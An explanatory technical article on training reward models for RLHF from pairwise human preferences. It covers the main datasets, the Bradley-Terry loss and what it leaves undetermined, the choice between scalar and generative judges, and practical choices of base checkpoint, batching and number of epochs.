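# Training reward models on pairwise human preferences: accuracy, calibration and response length

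## What a reward model is and what it is trained on

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which is higher for responses that people are likely to prefer. Developers train it by showing people two responses to the same prompt, recording which one each person picks, and adjusting the network until the picked response tends to receive the higher score. This is one step of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which then trains a language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The language model being trained is called the "policy", a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system changes its behaviour to collect more reward.

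Developers want a score of this kind because no formula captures most of what makes a written answer good. A program can check a sum, but faithfulness and clarity are much harder to check. Developers could instead train on answers that people wrote, but *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) notes that this training objective does not distinguish an invented fact from a slightly wrong synonym. People see such differences quickly. Critics had also faulted ROUGE, the usual automatic measure of summary quality at the time, for agreeing poorly with human judgment. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls it a core intuition of the field that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

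People cannot do all the scoring themselves, though. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) sampled two million responses in each policy training run, but they had 5,000 human judgments for the simplest tasks and 60,000 for summarization. Lambert puts the 2026 price of one human preference at a dollar or more, so having people score every response in such a run would cost at least two million dollars. A reward model trained on thousands of human judgments can score millions of responses without anyone reading them.

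### From a prompt to a policy

In one example from Stiennon and colleagues, the prompt is a Reddit post together with the task of summarizing it. The poster, a 20-year-old man, is nervous about his first ever date and asks for tips. The next day, he and a girl he met at a festival will cycle half an hour to the beach. The paper gives summaries from two models. In one, he is going to the beach with a girl he met a few days ago and wonders what to bring and what to do. The other includes the first date, the cycling and his nervousness, and ends with thanks.

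Suppose a labeler picks the second summary, perhaps because it matters to the whole post that this is a first date. The researchers store the post, the chosen summary and the rejected one as a preference pair. The pair doesn't record the labeler's reason or, in its simplest form, how close the decision was.

To build the scorer, Stiennon and colleagues took a language model that could already summarize and added a small output layer that produces one number. At first the numbers are meaningless. For each stored pair, training raises the score of the chosen summary relative to that of the rejected one. If the two beach summaries score 0.6 and 1.4 after training, the reward gap is 0.8. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the statistical assumption behind the usual loss function, this gap means a 69 percent chance that a labeler prefers the second summary.

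A reward model can memorize its training pairs, so researchers set some pairs aside and count how often the model gives the chosen response the higher score. This share is the validation accuracy, and random guessing gives 50 percent. A pair counts as correct whether the gap between the two scores is small or large, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether a predicted probability of preference, such as 69 percent, is reliable.

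Developers can then use the scores in two main ways. In best-of-n, the developer samples n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, which leaves the policy unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the policy produces a response, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward as the policy moved away from its starting point, partly to keep its summaries similar to those in the reward model's training data, since scores for unfamiliar kinds of text may be unreliable. Ziegler and colleagues had already encountered this problem. They compared a summarizer whose reward model kept receiving new human choices during training with one whose reward model was trained only on the original model's output. On Reddit posts, labelers preferred the first summarizer 71 percent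 of the time.

### Why people compare and do not rate

In early experiments, Ziegler and colleagues asked people for absolute scores, something like marks out of ten, and found that they had trouble making consistent fine distinctions. Tests on synthetic tasks also confirmed that comparisons were almost as useful as absolute scores. They report this in a footnote without figures, so it reflects practical experience more than measurement, but later authors also favoured comparisons. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still describes comparisons as often easier and more reliable than assigning scores.

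Annotators can compare more than two responses at a time. Ziegler and colleagues showed them four, because a person who has read the prompt once can judge several continuations with little extra work. Ratings are also still used. Lambert describes five-step and eight-step scales on which annotators mark how much better one response is than the other, though developers commonly reduce these marks to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

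A preference pair records only that one response was preferred to the other. It doesn't show whether both are wrong or both are excellent. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore describes a reward model as a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measuring device.

### From Atari games to chat assistants

The method was used on other tasks before it was applied to text. Lambert traces it to experiments in which people scored a learning agent's actions one by one, and he names a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues as the primary reference. In that work, people compared short clips of Atari gameplay. A network learned to predict their choices, and the game-playing agent trained to maximize the predicted reward.

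Ziegler and colleagues, at OpenAI, applied the idea to language with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Continuing a passage in a positive tone or with vivid description took very little data. With 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the tuned model's text to the untuned model's 86 percent of the time. Summarization went less well because the models became "smart copiers", as the researchers called them, and lifted whole sentences from the source. The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and some labelers apparently used copying as a quick sign that a summary was accurate. The resulting labels favored copying, and the reward model fit these labels well enough to favor it too.

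Stiennon and colleagues therefore changed how they collected the labels, giving labelers detailed instructions, answering their questions in a shared chat room and monitoring how often labelers and researchers agreed. People preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the human-written reference summaries 61 percent of the time, against 43 percent for a model about ten times larger trained only to imitate human summaries.

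After that the prompts widened from one task to almost anything a user might ask. According to Lambert, OpenAI used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model for InstructGPT in 2022. OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT described the same method with slight differences in data collection. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic describe updating both the reward model and the policy about once a week and giving each new policy to the people supplying the comparisons.

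### The datasets behind the evidence

Published research on reward models relies on a few public datasets, because companies seldom release the human judgments behind their own products. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose makers have released both all their human preference data and the methods they used to collect it. Much of what people outside the large companies can learn about reward models therefore depends on what the public datasets contain.

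The oldest dataset still in regular use is the TL;DR ("too long; didn't read") data of Stiennon and colleagues. It holds 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, made by labelers hired through a freelancing platform and two labeling services. The researchers kept only posts whose original summary was 24 to 48 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, to limit the influence of length on the judgments.

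Anthropic's helpful and harmless data comes from open-ended conversations between crowdworkers and language models, most of which had 52 billion parameters. At each turn, the worker chose between two possible replies. In the helpfulness conversations, workers asked for help with any text-based task and chose the better reply. In the harmlessness conversations, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the worse reply. Bai and colleagues mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. A reward model's score therefore reflects only the qualities its annotators were asked to judge. When Bai and colleagues trained a reward model mainly on one of the two qualities, it did much worse than chance on the other, but training on a mixture of the data taught it both.

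The WebGPT comparisons cover factual question answering. They come from an OpenAI project that trained a language model to answer questions using a web browser and had people judge the answers.

UltraFeedback, released in October 2023, contains no human judgments because GPT-4, an OpenAI model, supplied all the labels. The prompts come from public collections of user questions and instructions, all in English. Developers commonly make pairs by matching the highest-rated response to a prompt with a randomly drawn lower-rated one. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) considers this kind of labeling better than careless human labeling, but points out that the resulting dataset can be no more accurate than its labeler. GPT-4 scored 86.0 percent on RewardBench, a test set for reward models, well behind the best reward models trained on carefully collected human data, and it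 tends to favour its own responses. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while model-made labels have low noise and high bias. Results on UltraFeedback therefore show how well a network reproduces GPT-4's judgments, and only indirectly how well it predicts people's.

Nvidia's HelpSteer series continued to use human annotators, under tighter controls. HelpSteer2-Preference (2024) has 9,125 samples and HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) has 40,476, with three to five independent annotators for each sample. The prompts in the newer set are real requests to chat assistants: 46 percent general, 22 percent about code, 20 percent in languages other than English and 12 percent on science and engineering. Over 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part, and those who worked on the specialist subsets needed a relevant degree, work experience or language fluency.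 Annotators compared two responses on a six-point scale, with "much better" for one response or the other at each end, and wrote a sentence or two of justification. Wang and colleagues then kept the three annotations that agreed most closely and dropped samples where even those three were more than two points apart, so the published data shows more agreement than there was among all the annotators.

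Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, collects votes from the public. Visitors enter prompts of their own, compare responses from two anonymous models, and vote for one or declare a tie. No one trains these voters or gives them a standard to apply, so their votes reflect what they like.

### Scalar models and judges that write out their reasoning

The network described so far is a scalar reward model, which takes in text and outputs a single number. A generative reward model is instead a language model that gives its judgment as text, usually after writing out some reasoning about the responses. *RRC* (2026) describes these as the two mainstream types and calls the scalar kind "discriminative". *RightDiff* (2026) further distinguishes off-the-shelf language models prompted to act as judges from models trained specifically for judging.

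Scalar models remain in wide use. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) still presents a transformer trained on pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss as the standard recipe for RLHF, though the labels may now come from people, a carefully prompted language model, or both. Scalar models are attractive because they are fast. They need only one pass through the network for each response, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes, and range in size from 350 million to 70 billion parameters. They are now used for somewhat fewer tasks, because developers often reward correct results directly in mathematics and other areas with checkable answers. Other tasks still rely on preference scores, sometimes within the same training run. For example, the final training stage of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, combined checkable problems with preference reward models.

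*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that because a preference pair never shows which quality decided the choice, a scalar reward model relies on patterns across many similar pairs and learns surface features that happen to correlate with being chosen. A judge model that reasons before giving its verdict can at least examine the content of the two responses, and it can spend more computation on hard cases. However, generating that reasoning for every response throughout training takes a lot of computation.

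It is unsettled whether generative or scalar reward models judge better. Lambert, in the September 2026 edition of his book, writes that generative models tend to trail existing reward models on tests made for reward models. However, Wang and colleagues report that training a generative model on their own dataset, HelpSteer3-Preference, improved on their scalar results. Their comparison is cleaner because the training data stayed the same, but it covers one dataset and one team's models.

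A more accurate judge may train a worse policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compares two kinds of generative judge for creative writing, one that reasons before giving a verdict and one that outputs only the verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of story pairs at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But the verdict-only judges produced policies with a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings. The rating came from a larger learned judge, also verdict-only, which may have biased the result, and a limited check with a different judge was inconclusive. The two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods, so reasoning alone may not explain the gap.

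Some researchers now combine the two designs. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) integrates a scalar and a generative model for efficiency. In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026), a language model writes out its reasoning about a set of responses, and a scalar model then scores the responses, taking both them and the reasoning as input. The scalar model is trained on human rankings with a statistical model that reduces to Bradley-Terry when there are only two responses to rank.

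## The Bradley-Terry loss and what it can and cannot determine

Scalar reward models usually learn from preference pairs through a formula that goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Statisticians have long used it to rank sports teams from match results. Reward modelling treats each response as a team and each human choice as a match result.

### From human choices to a loss

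Give every response a positive number called its strength. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that a person picks response A over response B with a probability equal to A's share of their combined strength:

P(A over B) = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

With strengths of 3 and 1, people pick A three times out of four. A network can output any number, including negative ones, so Lambert follows the common practice of writing each strength as exp(r), the exponential of a score r. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the strength of A then gives an expression that contains only the reward gap, the score of A minus the score of B:

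P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap))

This is the logistic function, usually written σ(gap). It equals 0.5 when the gap is zero, approaches 1 as the gap becomes large and positive, and approaches 0 as it becomes large and negative. The strengths of 3 and 1 become scores of 1.10 and 0, and σ(1.10) is again 0.75.

Nobody observes the scores, so training looks for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the choices are independent of one another, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and changing the sign turns a quantity to maximize into one to minimize. For a single preference pair, with the gap now meaning the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, the result is:

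loss = −log σ(gap) = log(1 + exp(−gap))

The two forms are equal, and both appear in the literature. The training objective is the average of this loss over all pairs. Lambert points out that the logarithm has to come before the averaging, because maximizing the average probability is a different problem. Lowering the model's probability for a recorded choice from 0.01 to 0.001 hardly changes the average probability, but it raises the loss for that pair by 2.3.

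This procedure is a form of logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a set of measurements. Here the outcome is which response the person chose, and the measurements are differences between the two responses. The language model usually converts each response into a long list of numbers, its representation, and a final layer computes the score as a weighted sum of these numbers plus a constant. Subtracting one score from the other cancels the constant, so the gap depends only on the weights and the difference between the two representations. If a developer froze everything below the final layer, fitting the weights would be ordinary logistic regression without an intercept, but training usually changes the lower layers too.

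The representations make the method workable with so few comparisons. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast reward modelling with the Chatbot Arena ranking, where 130 language models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons. That is an average of over 26,000 for each model, which is ample for estimating 130 separate scores. A preference dataset typically contains each response only once, so N responses yield N/2 comparisons, far below the theoretical minimum for estimating N separate scores. A reward model must also score responses that nobody has compared. It can do this only because similar responses have similar representations, so a comparison between two responses also changes the scores of others like them.

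### How strongly each pair affects the network

Training changes the network in small steps that lower the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is σ(gap) − 1, so each step pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected response's score down, both in proportion to 1 − σ(gap). This is the probability that the model currently gives to the choice the person did not make.

| Reward gap | Predicted probability of the recorded choice | Loss | Force on each score |
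|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |

The model ranks the pair with a gap of −1 incorrectly, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the gap is about six times as large for this pair, in absolute value, as for the pair with a gap of 2. The gradient never reaches zero, so training keeps widening the gap even for correctly ranked pairs. Its size also never exceeds 1, so it is only slightly larger for a pair with a gap of −5 than for one with a gap of −3. The loss does not distinguish the model's mistakes from the annotator's. If an annotator clicks the wrong button on an easy pair, training treats the result as a serious error by the model, and the gradient is close to its maximum size.

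The size of the update to the network depends on the distance between the two responses' representations as well as on the force on their scores. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the update to the final layer's weights is proportional to the product of the two. Suppose the pair with a gap of 2 consists of two very different responses, 7 units apart, while the pair with a gap of −1 consists of two nearly identical responses, 1 unit apart. The correctly ranked pair then produces an update of 0.83, and the misranked pair an update of 0.73. For the layers below, the paper derives an upper limit on the update that contains the same two factors, so the relationship there is looser. The pairs that change the network most are therefore those that the model ranks badly wrong and whose representations are also far apart.

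Xie and colleagues checked this by grouping pairs with nearly the same gap and measuring their updates. Within each group, the updates grew with the distance between the two responses' representations. On RewardBench, the smallest updates came from reasoning pairs, in which a correct solution may differ from an incorrect one by a single error. Safety pairs often contrast a refusal with a full answer, and their representations were much further apart.

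Their remedy, NormBT, divides each pair's loss by the distance between the representations of its two responses, measured relative to a running average. They tested it on two language models of about 2 and 3 billion parameters, each trained on two datasets of 80,000 pairs. NormBT consistently improved the reward models, with gains of over 5 percent on RewardBench's reasoning category. Xie and colleagues justify the method by assuming that a short distance marks a subtle but real difference in quality, which they expect in well-curated data. In a noisier dataset, two similar responses may be about equally good, and NormBT would then give more weight to labels that are nearly random.

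### What the choices leave open

Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, adding the same number to both doesn't change it. In the earlier example, the two beach summaries scored 0.6 and 1.4. A model that scored them 100.6 and 101.4 would fit the labeler's choice equally well. *From Approximation to Emergence* proves that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to the scores leaves every predicted probability the same.

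Scores for different prompts are not comparable, because no preference pair connects the prompts. If a summary scores 1.4 and an answer to a cooking question scores 3, the cooking answer is not necessarily better. The preference data do not determine the overall level of a prompt's scores. The bias term in the final layer, for example, gets no gradient from the loss. Differences in level between prompts come from the network's initial weights and from side effects of learning the score differences within each prompt.

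The same problem arises with images. In *PieAPP*, Prashnani, Cai and colleagues (2018) trained a network on pairwise choices to predict how distorted a picture looks compared with the original. They treat each original as having its own scale and point out that comparing distorted versions of two different originals makes no sense. They could still fix the zero point by subtracting the network's score for the original compared with itself. Most prompts to a chat assistant have no natural reference response. Developers sometimes subtract a running mean from the rewards, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists as a common adjustment, but this shifts all the scores together and doesn't put different prompts on one scale.

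The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't determine the overall level of reward for each prompt, but this does little harm in the main uses of a reward model. Best-of-n only compares responses to the same prompt. For reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard formula for the best policy, in which each response's probability is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt multiplies all these values by the same factor, which cancels when they are normalized. The missing level does cause a problem if a developer applies one cutoff to all prompts, for instance by discarding every response that scores below 2, because the cutoff would be stricter for some prompts than for others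 for no reason that the preference data support.

The choices also don't show which quality people were responding to, and Lamparth and colleagues note that a larger sample does not remove this ambiguity. If every chosen answer in a dataset is both more accurate and more polite than the rejected one, separating the two qualities requires new pairs in which the more accurate answer is the less polite one.

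### Why the gaps can grow without limit

If a network ranks every training pair correctly, doubling all its scores doubles the gap between the two scores in each pair, which lowers the loss on every pair. For one pair, a gap of 2 gives a loss of 0.127, a gap of 4 gives 0.018 and a gap of 8 gives 0.0003. The loss keeps falling towards zero but never reaches it, so no finite set of scores minimises the loss.

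This happens because each pair has only one label. If ten people judged the same pair and seven picked the same response, the loss would be lowest at a gap of about 0.85, where the predicted probability is 70 percent. A larger gap would increase the loss on the three dissenting votes by more than it reduced the loss on the other seven. With a single vote, the observed share is 100 percent, and the predicted probability reaches 100 percent only if the gap is infinite.

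Statisticians knew of this problem long before reward models existed. Butler and Whelan, in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, describe configurations of data for which the estimated probabilities are 0 or 1 and finite scores don't exist, and they give a graph-theoretic procedure for analysing them. Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, derive conditions for finite estimates when only some pairs have met and some contestants win almost every time. The problem might arise in sport when a team has never lost, but it is normal in preference data. If each response appears in one pair with one label, then giving every response its own score could always rank every pair correctly. A reward model's score gaps are limited because all responses share the same network weights and training stops early.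 Lambert describes a single pass through the data as the most common practice.

Large reward gaps also make predictions for other pairs sensitive to small errors. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds of A beating C are the odds of A beating B times the odds of B beating C. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) gives an example in which a dataset implies a 99 percent chance that A beats B and a 2 percent chance that B beats C, and therefore a 67 percent chance that A beats C. Two trained models both learn the 2 percent correctly, but one predicts a 99.99 percent chance that A beats B and the other predicts 98.01 percent, each within one percentage point of the data. The first model then implies a 99.5 percent chance that A beats C, and the second implies 50.1 percent.

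Sun and colleagues reach a related conclusion from theory. They prove that, under certain conditions, a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss converges to the true rewards, up to a constant, as the number of comparisons grows. The conditions include a smooth true reward, training that comes close to the lowest possible loss, and few pairs with probabilities near 0 or 1. In their formula, an error in a predicted probability p produces an error in the reward gap that is roughly 1/(p(1 − p)) times as large. This factor is 4 when p is 50 percent and 101 when p is 99 percent. They conclude that comparisons should be between responses that are fairly close in reward. In their own model of annotators, however, people label close pairs less reliably.

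### The assumptions about people

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) cites a large body of work showing that this kind of fitting recovers the true scores when the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. Sun and colleagues give one set of assumptions about annotators under which choices would follow the model. They assume that each response has a fixed true value, and that each annotator adds a personal bias to the value of each response and picks the one with the higher total. They also assume that the difference between the two biases varies across annotators according to the same logistic distribution for every pair. Under these assumptions, a prediction of 69 percent means that 69 percent of annotators would pick that response.

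The exact shape of the distribution probably matters little. If the biases are normally distributed, the result is Thurstone's 1927 model, which has a similar S-shaped curve. The more serious assumptions are that quality lies on a single scale, that preferences are transitive and that annotators differ only at random. If A beats B and B beats C, the model implies that A beats C and also fixes how often. For example, if A beats B and B beats C 75 percent of the time each, the odds are three to one in both cases, so A must beat C with odds of nine to one, or 90 percent of the time.

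Prashnani and colleagues tested these predictions directly. They took six sets of 15 distorted images and had 100 people judge every pair within each set, 630 pairs in all. They then fitted one score to each image and compared the probabilities implied by the scores with the shares of people who had chosen each image. The two matched closely across the whole range. This is strong evidence, because each set contains 105 pairs but only 14 independent score differences, so the scores could not have reproduced 105 unrelated numbers. If the preferences had contained large cycles, or if people had used a different scale for different pairs, the match would have been poor. The fit remained good when the researchers used only ten comparisons for each image and 40 judgments for each comparison.

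However, the test covered only one narrow question, which of two images looks more like the original. The researchers also analyzed overall shares without tracking individuals from pair to pair, so stable differences between people could have averaged out. Even with 100 judgments, a measured share can differ from the true one by several percentage points, which is enough to hide small departures from the model.

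Most language datasets do not allow the same check, since they contain few votes for each pair and rarely compare one response with many others. The case against the single scale is therefore partly theoretical. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* describes the ideal score as a weighted sum of separate qualities, such as accuracy and clarity. Such a sum predicts choices well as long as everyone uses the same weights for a given prompt. The weights can change between prompts because each prompt has its own scale. This may help explain why the reward model that Bai and colleagues trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data learned both, since the request often indicates which quality matters more. The single scale fails when two people weigh the qualities differently for the same prompt.

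Such differences between people can break transitivity even if each person is consistent. For example, three equally large groups of annotators might rank three responses differently, the first as A, B, C, the second as B, C, A, and the third as C, A, B. Two thirds of annotators then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same score, so it predicts an even split for every pair, although each pair has a clear majority. Sun and colleagues credit Munos and colleagues (2023) with raising this objection to the use of Bradley-Terry in RLHF.

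*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* asserts that human preferences are not transitive but gives no measurements of how common such cycles are among real annotators. Disagreement alone, such as the wide splits among some HelpSteer3-Preference annotators, doesn't show that they are common, because the Bradley-Terry model also predicts split votes whenever two responses are about equally good. To tell a close call from a lasting difference in taste, researchers would need to know which annotator made which choice across many pairs.

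The same guide adds that the model gives a response the same score whatever the alternative, although a short answer may seem clear next to a rambling one and thin next to a thorough one. The basic model also has no outcome for a tie, though some variants of the loss add one. These objections describe ways the model could fail on language data, but not how large the resulting errors are.

### Is the right order enough?

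Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model doesn't need to get these probabilities right. To choose the best of several responses, a developer only needs the model to rank them correctly. Any transformation of the true reward that preserves the order, a property they call order consistency, gives the same winner even if it distorts the gaps between rewards. The Bradley-Terry loss is one way to achieve this, but it also involves estimating probabilities, which may be harder than what the developer needs to do.

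They also prove that a model trained on fallible annotators' labels will put most pairs in their true order if it agrees with the labels often enough. The proof assumes only that annotators are right at least half the time and become more reliable as the difference in quality grows, which holds in both the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models. But even 99.5 percent agreement with the labels guarantees the correct order for only about 72 percent of pairs at best, and no model can agree that often with labels that contain many errors. The approach is therefore sound in principle, but the theorem guarantees little for typical datasets.

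One alternative to Bradley-Terry is an ordinary classifier. It treats each response as a separate example, labelled 1 if the annotator chose it and 0 if not. The classifier learns to predict the label from the response's representation, and its output before conversion to a probability serves as the reward. This output reflects how likely a response is to win against a random opponent, so it depends on which opponents the dataset contains. One practical advantage is that developers can use almost any standard classification method, including ones based on decision trees, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss needs a model that scores both responses with the same network.

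Sun and colleagues compared the approaches in more than 12,000 runs, using responses from six language models to prompts from Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. They trained small reward models on fixed representations of these responses, then used each one to pick the best of 500 responses and measured how much the choice improved on the base model's usual output. The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley-Terry models, and did so at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. Their performance also fell less as label errors increased, but the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10 percent of the labels were wrong.

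The experiments used an existing reward model instead of people to supply the labels, added errors at rates from 5 to 38 percent, and also used reward-model scores to measure success. The errors followed a logistic curve, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. The simulation contained no preference cycles or differences in taste between annotators, so neither can explain the classifiers' advantage. The advantage may reflect how easily small networks learn from noisy data under each loss, and it might not carry over to a large language model trained in full.

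Sun and colleagues also used these experiments to challenge the custom of comparing only responses to the same prompt. They show that, under fairly general conditions, two responses to different prompts differ more in quality on average than two responses to the same prompt, which makes them easier to label correctly. In their tests, training on cross-prompt pairs produced better reward models, especially when the responses to each prompt were very similar. In principle, cross-prompt labels could also supply the missing common scale. But a simulated annotator can compare a poem with a piece of code by subtracting their scores, and if that annotator is a reward model trained only on same-prompt pairs, the preference data it was trained on did not determine that difference. It is also unclear what a person would be judging in such a comparison.

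The argument from order applies fully to best-of-n, the method Sun and colleagues used for their tests. It is weaker for reinforcement learning with a penalty. Lamparth and colleagues point out that two reward models can rank every pair the same way and still produce different policies, though they don't present their analysis as a reply. For example, multiplying all the rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing the penalty strength β by ten. Suppose the starting policy produces two responses equally often and β is 1. If their rewards differ by 0.8, the best policy under the penalty produces the better response in 69 percent of the cases where it produces one of the two. If they differ by 8, it does so in 99.97 percent of those cases.

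A developer can correct a uniform change in the scale of the rewards by adjusting β. If a reward model stretches some gaps between rewards and shrinks others, no single value of β can undo the distortion, even if the model ranks every response correctly. The policy will then shift too far towards some responses and not far enough towards others. When the rewards are used to train a policy, the sizes of the gaps therefore matter as well as their signs, and with one label per pair these sizes depend heavily on how the reward model was trained.

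## Fitting the network: starting point, batches, epochs and amount of data

A reward model starts as a language model, because a few thousand comparisons are too few for a network to learn language from scratch. The last layer of a language model turns the representation at each token into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores predict the next token. Developers replace this layer with one that outputs a single number, the reward.

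They read this number at the last token of the response. In a standard language model, the computation at each token uses only that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's representation can reflect the whole prompt and response. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used this setup in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They gave the new layer small random weights and no bias term, then trained it together with the rest of the network. Texts in a batch differ in length, so they added padding tokens to the shorter ones and read the score at the last real token. They did not truncate any texts, so the network scored even the longest answers in full.

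The reward model can be much smaller than the policy. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used one reward model with 6 billion parameters for policies of every size, up to 175 billion. A reward model with 175 billion parameters could reach a lower validation loss, but its training was less stable and using it in reinforcement learning took far more computation. In preliminary experiments, the smaller reward models led to equally strong policies. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) also used small networks, of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, to limit computation, although they accept that larger ones do better.

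### Choosing the starting checkpoint

Developers have to decide which saved version of a language model, or checkpoint, to start from. The InstructGPT team got similar results starting from plain GPT-3, from a version tuned on human-written answers and from a version tuned on public language tasks.

Later evidence suggests the opposite. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from several checkpoints of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. The reward model that started from the raw checkpoint, trained only to predict text, scored 72.9 on RewardBench. The one that started after supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers) scored 84.2, with most of the gain coming from safety pairs and difficult chat pairs. Starting from later training stages lowered the score, to 81.6 after tuning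 on preference pairs and to 80.2 after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Only one model family had public checkpoints from every stage, so this decline may not occur in others.

The amount of training data may explain why the two teams disagree. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on rankings for 33,000 prompts, while Ahrabian and colleagues used HelpSteer2-Preference, which has about 9,000 samples. A reward model trained on less preference data has less chance to learn what its starting checkpoint lacks.

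Ahrabian and colleagues also compared 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10 billion parameters. They trained each model on the same data and tuned the learning rate (the size of each update) separately for each. At the time, more than half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench used a Llama 3 model as their base. Replacing a Llama 3 model with the best model of similar size raised the score by 3 to 14 percent in relative terms, and Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models consistently did better than their Llama counterparts.

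Testing 40 candidate models took about 4,500 GPU-hours, so the researchers looked for a way to choose that needed less computation. Several public language-model tests correlated with reward-model performance at 0.8 or more, but the models that scored highest on these tests often did not make the best reward models. A formula combining four test results with the number of parameters identified the top models better than any single test. However, the researchers fitted the final formula to the same 40 models, so it would probably be less accurate on new ones.

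The ranking of base models also seems to depend on the training data. Liu and colleagues trained various models on 26 million preference pairs. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 85.8 across seven reward-model tests, against 82.8 for Gemma-2-9B and 75.4 for Qwen2.5-7B. They used one learning rate for all final runs, which may have suited some models better than others. Still, a developer with a different dataset cannot rely on either ranking.

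Some developers train the network on other preference data before the main training. Bai and colleagues first used comparisons derived from public websites such as Stack Exchange and Reddit, so that the network would learn more from the human comparisons that followed. Extra preference data does not always help. Liu and colleagues trained one reward model on each of 39 popular public datasets and another on all of them combined. The best single dataset gave an average score of 69.4, and the combination gave 68.9. They mixed the datasets in one run, so the result does not rule out a benefit from using them in a separate, earlier stage.

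### Forming batches

Each training step averages the loss over a batch of pairs and then updates the network once. How developers assign pairs to batches matters when several pairs share a response. InstructGPT's labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which produced six to 36 pairs per prompt.

At first, the researchers shuffled all these pairs into one dataset. The network overfit within a single pass, improving on the training pairs while its predictions for unseen pairs got worse. In a ranking of nine, each response belongs to eight pairs. Shuffling scatters these pairs across the dataset, so the network can receive eight separate updates on the same text, and a single pass has some of the effect of several. The Bradley-Terry loss also treats the pairs as independent, although they are far from it. If a labeler badly misjudges one response, up to eight pairs contain the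 mistake.

The researchers solved this by keeping all pairs from one prompt in the same batch. The network scores each of the nine responses once, and these scores give the gaps for all 36 pairs. Each response therefore contributes to only one update per pass. Training averages the 36 losses, so a ranking of nine does not count six times as much as a ranking of four. The overfitting stopped, validation accuracy and loss improved considerably, and training needed much less computation. With 64 prompts in each batch, a single update could use up to 2,304 pairs.

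Aouad and colleagues avoided the problem by sampling 600 responses to each prompt and dividing them into 300 pairs, so that no response appeared in more than one pair.

Batch size seems to matter less than batch composition. Liu and colleagues used 256 pairs per batch in early experiments and 10,240 in final runs. For 26 million pairs, this cuts the updates in one pass from about 100,000 to about 2,500. They saw no change in final performance, and the larger batches reduced computation by about 35 percent.

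### Why training usually stops after one pass

An epoch is one pass through the training data. The InstructGPT team found that changing the learning rate by up to 50 percent made little difference, but that training for several epochs quickly overfit the network and visibly worsened its validation loss.

Extra passes keep widening the gaps of pairs that the network already ranks correctly, and the network can also start to memorize mislabeled pairs. Both effects make its predictions more extreme, which raises the loss on misranked unseen pairs. A misranked pair has a loss of 1.31 if its gap is −1 and 4.02 if its gap is −4. Validation loss can therefore get worse even if the network ranks as many unseen pairs correctly as before.

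Extra epochs don't seem to improve accuracy either. OpenAI's WebGPT team allowed up to six epochs and stopped where validation accuracy was best, which was after one epoch for all three sizes of reward model (760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters).

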